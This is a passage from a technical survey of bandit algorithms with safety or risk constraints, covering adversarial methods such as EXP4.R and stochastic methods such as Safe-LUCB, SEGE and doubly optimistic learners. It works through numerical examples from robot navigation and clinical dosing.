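An adversary fixes each round's context and the costs and risks of all K arms, which lie between 0 and 1. As before, the learner sees only the cost and risk of the arm it draws. The word "adversary" means that the guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of costs and risks, and doesn't imply a real opponent. Sun and colleagues have in mind a mobile robot, for which the risk of turning left depends on its position and surroundings. The robot's successive positions are unlikely to be independent draws from one distribution.

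The learner also has a set Π of experts, which are policies that recommend a probability for each arm in a given context. For example, one expert might avoid every obstacle while another heads straight for the goal. The learner can mix experts just as it can mix arms, and a mixture can meet a limit at a lower cost than any single expert that meets it.

Sun and colleagues aim to keep the average risk over the whole run close to β or below it. Ideally, the expected risk of the learner's random choice would stay at or below β in every round, as Pacchiano and colleagues require, but no learner can guarantee this against an adversary, because it sees an arm's risk only after pulling it.

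### One round of EXP4.R

EXP4.R extends EXP4, an older algorithm for adversarial contextual bandits. Like EXP4, it keeps a weight w(i) for each expert i, and all the weights start out equal. It adds a penalty λ, which starts at zero. Each round has six steps:

1. Average the experts' recommendations, using the weights, to get a probability p(a) for each arm.
2. Draw an arm and observe its cost and risk.
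3. Divide both numbers by the probability of the arm drawn. These are the estimates for that arm, and the estimates for all other arms are zero.
4. Calculate each expert's estimated cost ŷ(i) and estimated risk ẑ(i) from the probabilities it recommended.
5. Multiply each weight by exp(−η·(ŷ(i) + λ·ẑ(i))), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
6. Replace λ with max{0, λ + η·(r − β − δηλ)}, where r is the observed risk.

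Here η is the step size and δ is a constant set to 3K, unlike in SafeOpt, where δ was a probability of failure.

The third step is called importance weighting. Suppose an arm has a risk of 0.8 and the learner draws it with probability 1/2. The estimate is 1.6 when the learner draws the arm and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. In the same way, the estimates are right on average for every arm, although the learner sees only one arm per round. But they can be very noisy. If the learner draws the same arm with probability 0.01, the estimate is 80 about once in a hundred rounds and 0 in the rest.

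The fifth step is a multiplicative weight update that shifts weight away from experts with a high combined loss, cost + λ·risk. When λ is zero, the update depends only on cost. As λ rises, a risky expert needs a lower cost to keep its weight.

Suppose there are two arms, A with a cost of 0.2 and a risk of 0.8, and B with a cost of 0.5 and no risk. There are two experts, one of which always recommends A and the other always B. Let β be 0.2 and η be 0.1. With two arms, δ is 6. If the learner draws A in the first round, the penalty becomes

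λ = 0 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06

A's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.490. It falls even though A is cheaper, because the estimate for B is zero when the learner does not draw B. Draws of B correct for this over time. If the learner draws A again in the second round, A's risk counts too. Its combined loss is 0.2 + 0.06 × 0.8, or 0.248, which the algorithm divides by the probability of 0.490. A's weight falls to 0.477, and the penalty becomes

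λ = 0.06 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2 − 6 × 0.1 × 0.06) ≈ 0.116

If the costs and risks stay the same, A has the lower combined loss until λ reaches 0.375, where 0.2 + 0.8λ equals 0.5. Above that, B does. The penalty should therefore settle around 0.375, and the learner should mix the two arms.

The term δηλ pulls λ back towards zero and stops it from growing without limit, but it also lets in some extra risk. For λ to stay at 0.375, the average risk has to exceed β by δηλ, which is 0.225 in this example. That is a large excess, but a step size of 0.1 is only meant for very short runs. The formula in the paper is

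η = √(ln|Π| / (T(K + 4)))

where |Π| is the number of experts. With two arms and two experts, this gives 0.1 for a run of about 12 rounds and 0.0034 for a run of 10,000. In the longer run, the excess at λ = 0.375 is less than 0.01.

The penalty works like the prices that Badanidiyuru and colleagues put on limited resources. If costs and risks came from a fixed distribution, the learner could pull arms at random for a while, estimate the right penalty and then keep it. Sun and colleagues point out that this fails against an adversary, who can change the risks afterwards, so EXP4.R updates λ every round.

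### Which mixtures the learner can compete with

Regret can be measured against the lowest-cost mixture of experts whose risk is at most β on average over the run, or against the lowest-cost mixture whose risk is at most β in every round. Suppose β is 0.3 and an expert's risk is 0 in half the rounds and 0.5 in the other half. Always following this expert meets the first requirement, since the average risk is 0.25, but not the second.

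The first benchmark is the natural one for a limit on the average, but Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that in general no learner can match it. Sun and colleagues restate the result as their Proposition 2.1. The proof is in an earlier version of their paper, Sun, Dey and Kapoor (2016), *Risk-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, and uses a game with two options and two kinds of round:

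| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward in a loose round | 1 | 0 |
| Reward in a tight round | 1 | −1 |
| Risk in a loose round, relative to the limit | 1 below | 1 below |
| Risk in a tight round, relative to the limit | 1 above | 1 below |

Option 1 always earns more, but it breaks the limit in tight rounds. The learner has to choose before it knows whether the round is tight or loose. The adversary plays tight rounds until the learner's share of option 1 falls to three quarters or less, then plays the same number of loose rounds and starts again.

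If a learner always chose option 1, the loose rounds would never begin, and its average risk would stay one unit above the limit. To meet the constraint, it has to choose option 2 often enough for them to begin. When they end, exactly half of all rounds so far have been loose, so choosing option 1 every time would have met the limit on average, with a reward of 1 per round. The loose rounds began at least halfway through the game so far, and by then the learner had chosen option 1 in at most three quarters of the rounds. Even if it chose option 1 in every loose round, its overall share of option 1 is at most 7/8, and so is its average reward. However long the game goes on, it keeps falling behind the reward from always choosing option 1 by at least 1/8 per round.

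In this game, the best reward in hindsight, plotted against the share of tight rounds, stays at 1 until half the rounds are tight, then falls to 0 when all of them are. Mannor and colleagues also showed that a learner can always attain the convex hull of such a curve, which here is the straight line from 1 down to 0. With a single constraint, no higher guarantee is possible. When half the rounds are tight, the learner can therefore be sure of 1/2 per round, instead of 1.

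The benchmark that Sun and colleagues use is easier to match. A mixture that stays within the limit even in tight rounds can choose option 1 at most half the time, so it earns only 1/4 per round in the same game. They must also assume that at least one mixture of experts, such as a cautious default, is safe in every round. Unlike SafeOpt, EXP4.R does not require this mixture to be identified in advance. But the theorem does not apply if every expert exceeds the limit in the same round.

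### How much excess risk remains

With this benchmark, Sun and colleagues prove that the expected average regret and the expected average violation are at most of the order

regret: √(K·ln|Π| / T)

violation: (K·ln|Π| / T)^(1/4)

Ignoring constants and the factor K·ln|Π|, a run of 10,000 rounds has an average regret of 0.01 and an average excess risk of 0.1. If β is 0.2, the average risk can therefore be 0.3. Halving the average excess takes 16 times as many rounds. The total excess keeps growing even as the average falls, from about 1,000 units after 10,000 rounds to about 8,000 after 160,000.

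The constants make the bound much weaker. With two arms and two experts, the formula in the 2016 proof allows average risk to exceed the threshold by 0.57 after 10,000 rounds, and this falls to 0.1 only after about 10 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and EXP4.R may do much better on ordinary data, but the theorem guarantees little for a trial with a few hundred patients.

The proof treats each round as a contest over the combined loss. The weights move to reduce it and λ moves to increase it, and standard results limit how far either can fall behind its best fixed choice. Suppose w is a fixed mixture of experts. To bound the regret, the proof has to deal with the sum

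Σₜ λₜ·(risk of w in round t − β)

If w is safe in every round, no term in this sum is positive, so the proof can drop the sum. If w is safe only on average, it may exceed the limit when λₜ is high and stay below it when λₜ is low. The positive terms then outweigh the negative ones, and the proof can no longer drop the sum.

The violation shrinks more slowly than the regret because breaking the limit can lower the learner's cost. A learner that takes too much risk may have a lower cost than the benchmark in every round, so its total cost can be lower by an amount of order T. The proof shows that the square of the total violation is at most of order √T times this difference, or T^(3/2). The total violation is then at most of order T^(3/4), and the average violation at most of order T^(−1/4).

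### A guarantee for a single run

These bounds hold in expectation, so a single run can do worse. EXP4.P.R, a second algorithm by Sun and colleagues, has bounds that hold with high probability. It adds a bonus to the weight update for experts that recommend arms the learner rarely plays.

The difficulty is the noise from importance weighting. The penalty multiplies the estimated risks, so a large λ also makes the noise larger. EXP4.P.R controls this with a number ε between 0 and 1/2, chosen in advance. The largest value that λ can reach is of order T^ε. A small ε keeps the estimates steady but limits how strongly the algorithm can respond to danger, while a large ε does the reverse. The average regret is of order T^((ε−1)/2) and the average violation of order T^(−ε/2). For 10,000 rounds, ignoring all other factors, this gives:

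| ε | Average regret | Average violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 0.01 | no useful limit |
| 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| close to 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

EXP4.R has an expected regret of 0.01 and an expected violation of 0.1 on the same scale. EXP4.P.R can approach either figure but not both at once. Sun and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve both with high probability.

### The simulated robot

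Sun and colleagues tested EXP4.R on a simulated robot in a square area divided into nine regions, with a waypoint in each. Dangerous waypoints have a risk of 1 and safe ones a risk of 0. The context consists of nine numbers that add up to 1 and describe how close the robot is to each waypoint. The risk is the sum of the numbers for the dangerous waypoints, so it rises gradually as the robot approaches one. (Because the robot's position depends on its earlier moves, this is really a problem with states.)

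The arms are the four moves up, down, left and right. The reward for a move is how much closer it brings the robot to the goal, or zero if it brings the robot no closer. Each expert assigns one move to each of the nine waypoints, which makes 4⁹, or 262,144, experts. When the robot is between waypoints, an expert weights the move assigned to each waypoint by how close the robot is to that waypoint. If the waypoints assigned "up" have 0.7 of the total weight, the expert recommends moving up with probability 0.7.

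For each risk threshold tested, the average risk converged to the threshold while the average cost kept falling. The cost usually fell more slowly when the threshold was lower. Ordinary EXP4 reduced its costs faster, but it did not control risk and chose routes through the dangerous region in the middle.

This is good evidence that the penalty works, at least in a small and simple environment, but it doesn't show that the robot avoided danger. With β = 0.2, a robot could spend one round in five right at a dangerous waypoint and still meet the limit. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation because it updates a weight for every expert in every round, and even this small task needed parallel computing. Sun and colleagues note that the experts here have a tree structure that would allow a faster implementation, but other sets of experts may not.

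### Safe rounds can pay for dangerous ones

Sun and colleagues would ideally keep the learner within the threshold in every round, but their theorem limits

(1/T)·Σₜ (rₜ(aₜ) − β)

where rₜ(aₜ) is the risk of the arm drawn in round t. In this sum, every round below β makes up for some of the excess in another, so a doctor could still give many patients in a row a drug above the limit and make up for it with a safer one later. The 2016 version of the paper called its algorithms "risk-aware" and the 2017 version called them "safety-aware", but the guarantees are the same. The earlier name fits them better.

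The penalty cannot fall below zero, so it does not itself store up credit for safe rounds. But after a long enough safe period it reaches zero, and EXP4.R then updates its weights by cost alone, as in the first round. The penalty rises again only after EXP4.R observes more high risks.

Later researchers have therefore studied a stricter measure, the positive violation. It adds up the excess in rounds above the limit and counts all other rounds as zero. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) explains that, under this measure, a learner cannot make up for large early violations by playing safely later.

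A learner that sees the whole constraint after each round can easily keep safe rounds from offsetting dangerous ones. The algorithm in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) does this by counting only the excess over the threshold when it updates the penalty. The paper credits Sinha and Vaze with nearly optimal guarantees for adversarial constraints in 2024. A bandit learner has a harder task because it sees the risk of only the arm it pulls.

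### Smaller violations, and violations that cannot cancel

The learner in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) uses earlier pulls to estimate the lowest plausible risk of each arm. From these estimates it works out which mixtures of arms might be within the limit, and it chooses among those mixtures instead of using the penalty.

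A plain average is a poor estimate when the risks change, because after 1,000 pulls of an arm, a new observation moves the average by only a thousandth of the difference between them. The algorithm therefore tracks the total violation and gives recent observations more weight when that total exceeds what chance would explain. If the risks come from a fixed distribution, this correction almost certainly never starts, and the estimate remains a plain average.

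The total violation is of order √T, whether the risks are fixed or adversarial. Ignoring constants, the average excess after 10,000 rounds is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for EXP4.R. The price is a weaker guarantee on reward. Against an adversary, the learner only keeps up with a fraction

ρ / (1 + ρ)

of what the best unconstrained strategy earns, where ρ is the margin by which the safest arm stays below the limit in its worst round. If some arm never carries any risk and β is 0.2, then ρ is 0.2 and the fraction is one sixth.

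A learner that knew the safest arm and the best strategy could earn this fraction by playing the safest arm five sixths of the time and following the best strategy otherwise. That mixture is within the limit in every round, so EXP4.R already competes with it. Bernasconi and colleagues have therefore reduced the violation without improving the guarantee on reward. Their learner doesn't need to know ρ. This matters because, as *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization* (2024) points out, ρ depends on future rounds when the constraints are adversarial.

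Bernasconi and colleagues also bound the positive violation, but only for risks with a fixed distribution. When an adversary chooses the risks, safe rounds can still offset dangerous ones. In *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) object to this offsetting and to the use of the weaker benchmark even when the risks change only slightly. They measure how much the risks change by C, the total distance, over all rounds and arms, between the true mean risks and the closest set of fixed values. If one arm's mean risk is 0.1 above its usual value in 100 rounds and nothing else changes, C is 10.

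Their bandit algorithm first pulls every arm about √T times. It then chooses among the mixtures that might be safe, much as in the previous method. The positive violation is of order √T + C, and the regret is of order √T + C√T, measured against the best mixture that meets the limit on average over the run. Mannor and colleagues showed that this benchmark is unattainable in general. The bounds are consistent with that result because C can be as large as T, in which case the bounds are useless.

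For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Method | Benchmark | Average regret | Average violation | Can safe rounds cancel dangerous ones? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXP4.R | best mixture that is safe in every round | 0.01 | 0.1 | yes |
| Bernasconi and colleagues, adversarial risks | a fraction of the best unconstrained strategy | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |
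| Bernasconi and colleagues, fixed risks | best mixture within the limit | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| Stradi and colleagues, C = 10 | best mixture that is safe on average | 0.11 | 0.011 | no |

The regret in the last row rises quickly as the risks become less stable. With C = 100, the bound is above 1 per round, which is more than a learner can lose. Stradi and colleagues suspect that bandit learners cannot avoid such an increase, but have not proved it. If the learner saw the losses and risks of all arms after each round, the regret would be only of order √T + C.

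Even this stricter measure does not protect every individual. Like Pacchiano and colleagues' constraint, it applies to the expected risk of the learner's mixture, so some people can still get an arm above the limit. Stradi and colleagues explain that if the measure used the arm drawn instead, even the best mixture could have a violation that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their opening phase is also hard to accept in a medical trial, because in a run of 10,000 rounds it gives each treatment, however dangerous, to about 100 patients.

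Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, limit the adversary to choosing the contexts, and assume that the rewards and costs in a given context come from fixed distributions. The learner can then use regression to predict both, and treat the task as an ordinary contextual bandit problem with adjusted rewards. Unlike EXP4.R, it does not have to keep a separate weight for every expert.

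When a safety constraint stays the same across rounds, a learner can satisfy it in every round with high probability, even without knowing it in advance. Sridharan and Yoo (2024) show this in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. They assume that the constraint belongs to a known class of functions, so that earlier rounds help the learner predict which actions are safe in the next one. When the constraint is linear, the regret is of order √T. If an adversary can choose new risks in every round, earlier rounds no longer provide this evidence.

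## Learning which arms are safe from random samples

When each arm's mean reward and mean risk stay fixed, the learner knows more about an arm after every pull and can eventually find out whether it is safe. Until then, it has to decide whether to play arms it is unsure about. Suppose the risk threshold β is 0.3, and a drug has harmed a quarter of the patients who have taken it, with a margin of error of 0.1, so its mean risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35. A pessimistic learner does not play it, because the upper bound on its risk is above β, but an optimistic learner may, because the lower bound is below β.

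A pessimistic learner will not try a new drug, because the drug's mean risk could be anything from 0 to 1, and so it never finds out whether the drug is safe. Such a learner needs at least one arm it knows is safe, and a way to learn about the others before it can play them outright. SafeOpt learns about an arm from neighbouring arms, which it assumes are similar. Other methods assume that the same few unknown weights determine the risk of every arm, or let the learner play an unfamiliar arm with a small probability.

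### Safe-LUCB and the cost of a tight limit

Some of the conservative bandits described earlier are linear, with the same unknown weights for every arm, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) adds a limit on risk to this model. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has to keep the mean risk of the arm it plays within the limit in every round, with high probability. It observes only the loss, but the risk depends on the same unknown weights in a known way.

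One motivating application is electricity pricing that must not overload the grid. Suppose a power company offers a discount to increase demand when there is plenty of wind. Each penny of discount adds the same unknown amount of demand, at most 10 megawatts, and the line has room for another 30 megawatts. The company wants to add as much demand as the line can carry.

Safe-LUCB begins with a pure exploration phase, in which it picks arms at random from those that would be safe whatever the weights were. For the company, these are discounts of up to 3 pence, which would add at most 30 megawatts even if each penny added 10.

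In the second phase, Safe-LUCB keeps a confidence set of all the weights that fit the data. It certifies an arm only if the arm is safe under all the weights in this set, and then plays the certified arm that could have the lowest loss. Suppose the true effect is 5 megawatts per penny, and the company has learned that it lies between 4 and 6. It can certify discounts of up to 5 pence, because 5 × 6 = 30, although 6 pence would also be safe.

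How much regret this caution adds depends on the slack, the distance between the limit and the risk of the best safe arm. If the company cannot afford a discount above 4.5 pence, its best choice adds 22.5 megawatts and leaves a slack of 7.5. It can certify that choice once it knows that each penny adds less than 6.7 megawatts, and from then on the limit adds no regret. Amani and colleagues show that if the learner knows the slack, a first phase of order log T rounds is enough. Regret is then of order √T, ignoring logarithms, the same as without a safety limit. Halving the slack makes the first phase about four times as long.

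If the company can afford any discount, its best choice is 6 pence, which is exactly at the limit. It can never certify this, because its estimate always contains some error. After n rounds of exploration the error is of order 1/√n, and the company may lose about that much in every later round. The total loss is then of order

n + T/√n

which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, this makes the regret about 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

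The T^(2/3) bound also applies if there is slack but the learner doesn't know how much, because it can't tell when to stop exploring. Amani and colleagues suggest a variant that estimates the slack during the first phase and ends that phase as soon as the estimate allows. The variant reduced regret in their simulations, but they do not prove a better bound for it. They also leave open whether any algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) when the slack is zero.

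### Blending a safe arm with a random one

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) uses the same linear model but puts the limit on the reward. The learner starts with a known baseline arm whose mean reward is at least b₀, and every arm it plays must, with high probability, have a mean reward of at least h. The threshold h has to be lower than b₀, and the difference between them limits how much the learner can explore.

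To explore, their algorithm SEGE (for "Safe Exploration and Greedy Exploitation") combines a safe arm with a random one:

x = (1 − ρ)·x_safe + ρ·u

where u is the random arm and ρ is its share. Suppose the arms are combinations of two drugs. The baseline is 60 mg of the first and 20 mg of the second, and the random arm is 10 mg and 80 mg. With ρ = 0.2, the patient gets 50 mg and 32 mg. This blend is itself an arm, so the constraint binds what each patient really receives.

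Because rewards are linear, the blend can fall below the safe arm by at most ρ times the largest possible difference in reward between two arms. In the paper's simulation, the baseline yields 2.24 and h is 20% lower, a gap of 0.448. No two arms can differ by more than 2, so the share ρ can be up to 0.448/2, or 0.224. Once SEGE finds arms whose lower confidence bound is at least b₀, it replaces the baseline with the one that has the highest lower bound. When it has explored enough, it plays the arm that looks best, provided that arm's lower bound is at least h.

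SEGE explores in about √T rounds, and its regret is of order √T·log T. It avoids the worse rate of Safe-LUCB because the best arm yields at least b₀, which puts it above the limit h by at least b₀ − h.

In 250 simulated runs, SEGE never played an arm with a mean reward below h. The comparison algorithm, whose constraint applied only to the total reward, went below h early on but had lower regret at first. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) later reduced the number of rounds spent on the baseline to order log T and relaxed some of Khezeli and Bitar's assumptions.

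Khezeli and Bitar present their guarantee as a step towards using bandits in clinical trials, but drugs are a hard case for a linear model. Two drugs that are safe separately can be harmful together, so a blend of two arms can be worse than either one. The permitted probability of failure also applies to each round separately, so the user has to reduce it over time to cover a whole run. In the simulation, it fell as the inverse square of the round number, which kept the total below 10%.

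### Mixing separate arms by chance

Nothing lies halfway between two separate drugs in the way that 5 pence lies between 4 and 6. For such arms, Pacchiano and colleagues let the learner randomise, and limit the expected risk of the random choice instead of the risk of the arm it ends up playing. In each round, their algorithm chooses the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σₐ π(a)·(upper bound on the reward of a)

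subject to

Σₐ π(a)·(upper bound on the risk of a) ≤ β

It is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about risk. Take the three drugs from the earlier example, where A has a mean reward of 0.9 and a mean risk of 0.6, B has 0.6 and 0.2, and C has 0.3 and 0. Suppose the learner knows only that C is harmless. The upper bound on A's risk starts at 1, so the learner may play A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise. If the bound falls to 0.75, the permitted probability rises to 0.4. In general it is

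(β − c₀) / (u − c₀)

where c₀ is the risk of the known arm and u is the upper bound for the new one. If the known arm is B, the learner can start with only a 12.5% chance of playing A.

This solves the problem of the untried drug, because even the most pessimistic learner can try it occasionally. However, some patients may draw A from the first round.

Pessimism about risk creates a further difficulty. The best mixture may fail the pessimistic test for a long time, and a learner that settled for something worse might never gather the data to correct this. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore make the algorithm more optimistic about reward, by multiplying the margins on the reward estimates by

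1 + 2/(β − c₀)

With C as the known arm this factor is about 7.7, and with B it is 21. The wide margins make the learner keep trying arms it has hardly sampled, but they also make it slower to stop playing poor ones. This is why their regret bound contains the factor 1/(β − c₀).

The learner also needs to know c₀. If it doesn't, it first has to play the safe arm until it has a good estimate of the distance to β. According to the analysis, with B as the safe arm, this takes between 18,000 and 74,000 rounds of a 100,000-round run.

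Some of this cost is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

max{√(KT), 1/(β − c₀)²}

With three arms, 100,000 rounds and B as the known arm, the lower bound is about 550, ignoring constants, while the paper's own bound is about 5,500. The lower bound doesn't show whether the margin has to multiply √(KT).

In a later version, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, replace the factor 1/(β − c₀) with

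(1 − r₀) / (β − c₀)

where r₀ is the mean reward of the known arm and 1 is the highest possible reward. For C the factor falls from 3.3 to 2.3, and for B from 10 to 4. A known arm close to the limit is therefore less of a handicap if it already works well, since the learner then has less to gain from exploring.

The 2024 paper also covers linear bandits with a limit on the arm played. That algorithm needs the set of arms to include every point on a straight line from the known safe arm to any other arm, so it cannot be used for separate drugs either.

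### Playing arms that might be safe

Chen and colleagues do not assume that a safe arm is known. Their constraint applies to the arm played, not to the expectation over a random choice, but violations are penalized rather than forbidden. The regret is the sum over all rounds of the penalty described earlier, which is the larger of the lost reward and the excess risk.

The algorithm keeps a lower bound on each arm's risk and an upper bound on its reward. It tries each arm once. After that, it sets aside every arm whose lower risk bound is above β and plays the one with the highest reward bound among the rest. Chen and colleagues call this doubly optimistic, because the algorithm treats each arm as being as safe and as rewarding as its bounds allow.

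They calculate the bounds from a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

It measures how easily one can tell outcomes that occur at rate a from outcomes that occur at rate b. It is zero when the rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If an arm has an average risk of ν̂ after n pulls, and ν̂ is above β, the arm remains a candidate in round t as long as

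n·d(ν̂‖β) ≤ ln t + 3·ln(ln t)

Suppose A's average risk matches its true value, 0.6. Then d(0.6‖0.3) is 0.192. In round 1,000 the right-hand side is 12.7, so the learner rules A out once it has played A 67 times. By round 100,000 the right-hand side has risen to 18.8, so the learner will have returned to A occasionally and played it about 98 times in total. These returns protect the learner against permanently dropping a safe arm after a run of bad luck.

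Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that grow more slowly, the expected number of pulls of any arm other than the best safe one is at most

ln T / max{d(μ‖μ*), d(ν‖β)}

where μ and ν are the arm's mean reward and risk. The first divergence counts only if the arm's reward is below μ*, the mean reward of the best safe arm, and the second only if its risk is above β. An arm that is both unsafe and inferior therefore goes as soon as the more obvious of its two faults becomes clear. Both the regret and the number of unsafe pulls grow only with ln T.

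These bounds are weak when an arm is very close to the limit or to the best reward. Chen and colleagues also give a bound that holds regardless of how close the arms are to these values, but it grows with √(KT·log T). For three arms and 100,000 rounds, this bound on regret is nearly 10,000, or about 0.1 per round.

### Why some unsafe pulls are unavoidable

Suppose an arm has a mean risk of 0.35, slightly above the limit of 0.30, and a higher reward than any safe arm. To find out that it should not play this arm, the learner has to tell a risk of 0.35 from one of 0.30. The divergence d(0.35‖0.30) is only about 0.0058, so over 100,000 rounds the formula gives

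ln(100,000) / 0.0058 ≈ 2,000 pulls

A cleverer algorithm could not do much better. Consider a second drug that is identical except that its risk is exactly 0.30. It is safe and the best choice, so a good learner should give it to almost everyone. The learner can tell the two drugs apart only by trying them. After n pulls of the first drug, the results are typically about e^(0.0058·n) times as likely under its true risk of 0.35 as under a risk of 0.30. After 2,000 pulls, this ratio is about 100,000 to 1.

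A learner that gave up on the second drug after 1,000 pulls would have evidence of only about 300 to 1. It would wrongly abandon the drug about once in 300 runs, and each time lose the benefit of the best drug for nearly 100,000 rounds. That averages about 300 lost rounds per run, which is of order √T and too many for a learner whose regret should grow only with ln T.

The lower bound that Chen and colleagues prove agrees with this. As T grows, the expected number of pulls of a wrong arm has to be at least about

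ln T / (d(μ‖μ*) + d(ν‖β))

For a tempting arm, one with a higher reward than any safe arm, the reward term is zero, so the lower bound is ln T / d(ν‖β), the same as the upper bound. This is about 1,990 pulls for a risk of 0.35. When an arm is both unsafe and inferior, the lower bound has a sum where the upper bound has a maximum, so the algorithm might pull such an arm up to twice as often as necessary.

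For a tempting arm and a limit of 0.30, the formula gives the following figures over 100,000 rounds:

| Mean risk of the arm | d(ν‖0.30) | Unsafe pulls | Excess risk per pull | Total excess risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.192 | 60 | 0.30 | 18 |
| 0.40 | 0.0226 | 510 | 0.10 | 51 |
| 0.35 | 0.0058 | 1,990 | 0.05 | 100 |
| 0.31 | 0.00024 | 49,000 | 0.01 | 490 |

The further an arm's risk is above the limit, the sooner the learner can recognise the arm as unsafe. Most unsafe pulls are therefore of arms only just above the limit, so Chen and colleagues prefer to measure the excess risk instead of counting unsafe pulls. The total excess is still larger for arms closer to the limit, because the number of pulls grows faster than the excess per pull shrinks.

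These are not strict minimums for a run of 100,000 rounds, because the theorem describes what happens as T grows without limit. The last row in particular is only a rough guide. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no outcomes, with rewards and risks independent of each other. Most importantly, it applies only to learners that do well on every problem of this kind, which rules out a doctor who makes no unsafe pulls by giving everyone a placebo but never finds a drug that works.

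A learner with prior knowledge can avoid unsafe pulls. SEGE does not need them, because the linear model lets it learn about distant arms by playing safe blends of arms. If the arms are unrelated, a learner can find out about an arm only by playing it, so it will sometimes play an unsafe one. Pacchiano and colleagues' learner also plays unsafe arms sometimes, even though it already knows a safe one.

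### How the optimistic learner performs

Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with two that choose mixtures of arms, one of them by Pacchiano and colleagues. They used four arms with risks of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and a limit of 0.5, and made each arm's reward equal to its risk. Always playing the third arm is then exactly as good as playing the second and fourth equally often. A mixing algorithm settles on one of these two policies by chance, so on average its unsafe pulls grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

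They then raised the third arm's reward to 0.6, which made playing it every time the best policy. Over 50,000 rounds, their algorithm made about 550 unsafe pulls, while the two mixing algorithms made at least 8,000. The lower-bound formula gives about 540 for this problem, so their algorithm had little room for improvement. A limit on mixtures can therefore expose many people to unsafe arms even when the best policy is a single safe arm.

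Chen and colleagues also tested versions based on Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws a plausible reward for each arm at random, given the data so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. The successful versions use random draws only for the reward and keep a cautious lower bound for the risk. Drawing the risk at random too, and excluding an arm if its draw is above β, fails when the best safe arm's risk is exactly β. However much data the learner has, a fixed share of that arm's risk draws will be above β, and each time the learner plays a worse arm.

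For a more realistic test, they used the results of a trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, and treated the observed rates as the true means:

| Dose | 0 mg | 25 mg | 75 mg | 150 mg | 300 mg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of patients who improved | 0.360 | 0.340 | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.537 |
| Share with infections | 0.160 | 0.259 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.293 |

With a limit of 0.21 on infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose, and 25 mg and 300 mg are unsafe. In runs of about 50,000 simulated patients, all versions stayed well within their theoretical bounds. The fully Bayesian version, which also derives its risk bound from the updated probabilities, did best. The simulated outcomes matched its starting assumptions well, which may have helped.

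A real trial of this kind would have far fewer than 50,000 patients. The main term of the bound on unsafe pulls is 81·ln t, which is about 880 after 50,000 patients and about 430 after 200. In a trial of 200 patients, the bound therefore guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the number of patients. Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 0.21 partly to keep the simulation manageable. With a limit of 0.20, they would expect to need 100,000 patients to get the share receiving 150 mg below about a third. Their guarantee is much better suited to a website with millions of visitors than to the clinical trials that motivated it.

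### Finding the best safe arm

A clinical trial usually ends with a recommendation, which may affect far more patients than took part in the trial. Identifying the best safe arm then matters more than limiting regret during the trial. To be about 95% sure that a risk of 0.35 is not 0.30, a learner needs a likelihood ratio of roughly 20 to 1, which takes about 520 pulls. A regret-minimising learner needs about 2,000 because a wrong decision would affect the whole rest of its run. If millions of later patients will take the recommended drug, 95% may not be enough for a trial either.

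*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) requires the learner to stay safe while it searches and to recommend a safe arm at the end. For linear rewards and risks, the paper proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds. It also studies a more general case that only requires reward and risk to be monotonic. *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) describes the earlier paper's clinical example, in which the learner chooses both a drug and a dose, and each dose has its own level of safety. If risk rises gradually with the dose, a pessimistic learner can start every drug at a low dose and increase it step by step. It has no such cautious way to try something new when the arms are separate drugs.

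Dose-finding methods make a stronger assumption, that a higher dose always works better. Chen and colleagues explain that these methods therefore look for the dose whose risk is closest to β. This assumption can make sense for a single drug, but it gives no basis for choosing between several.

Wang and colleagues fix the confidence they want and let the search run until they reach it. A trial with money for only 300 patients instead has to minimise the chance of a wrong recommendation using 300 pulls. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (2025) notes that researchers have studied this fixed-budget version less. According to its survey, the first constrained method, from 2020, explored inefficiently. A 2022 method instead adapted successive rejects, an algorithm that divides the budget into phases, samples all the remaining arms equally in each phase,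 and drops the worst one at the end of it. The 2025 paper itself considers experiments with several measures of success and no main one, so its problem is not simply to maximise a reward within a safety limit.

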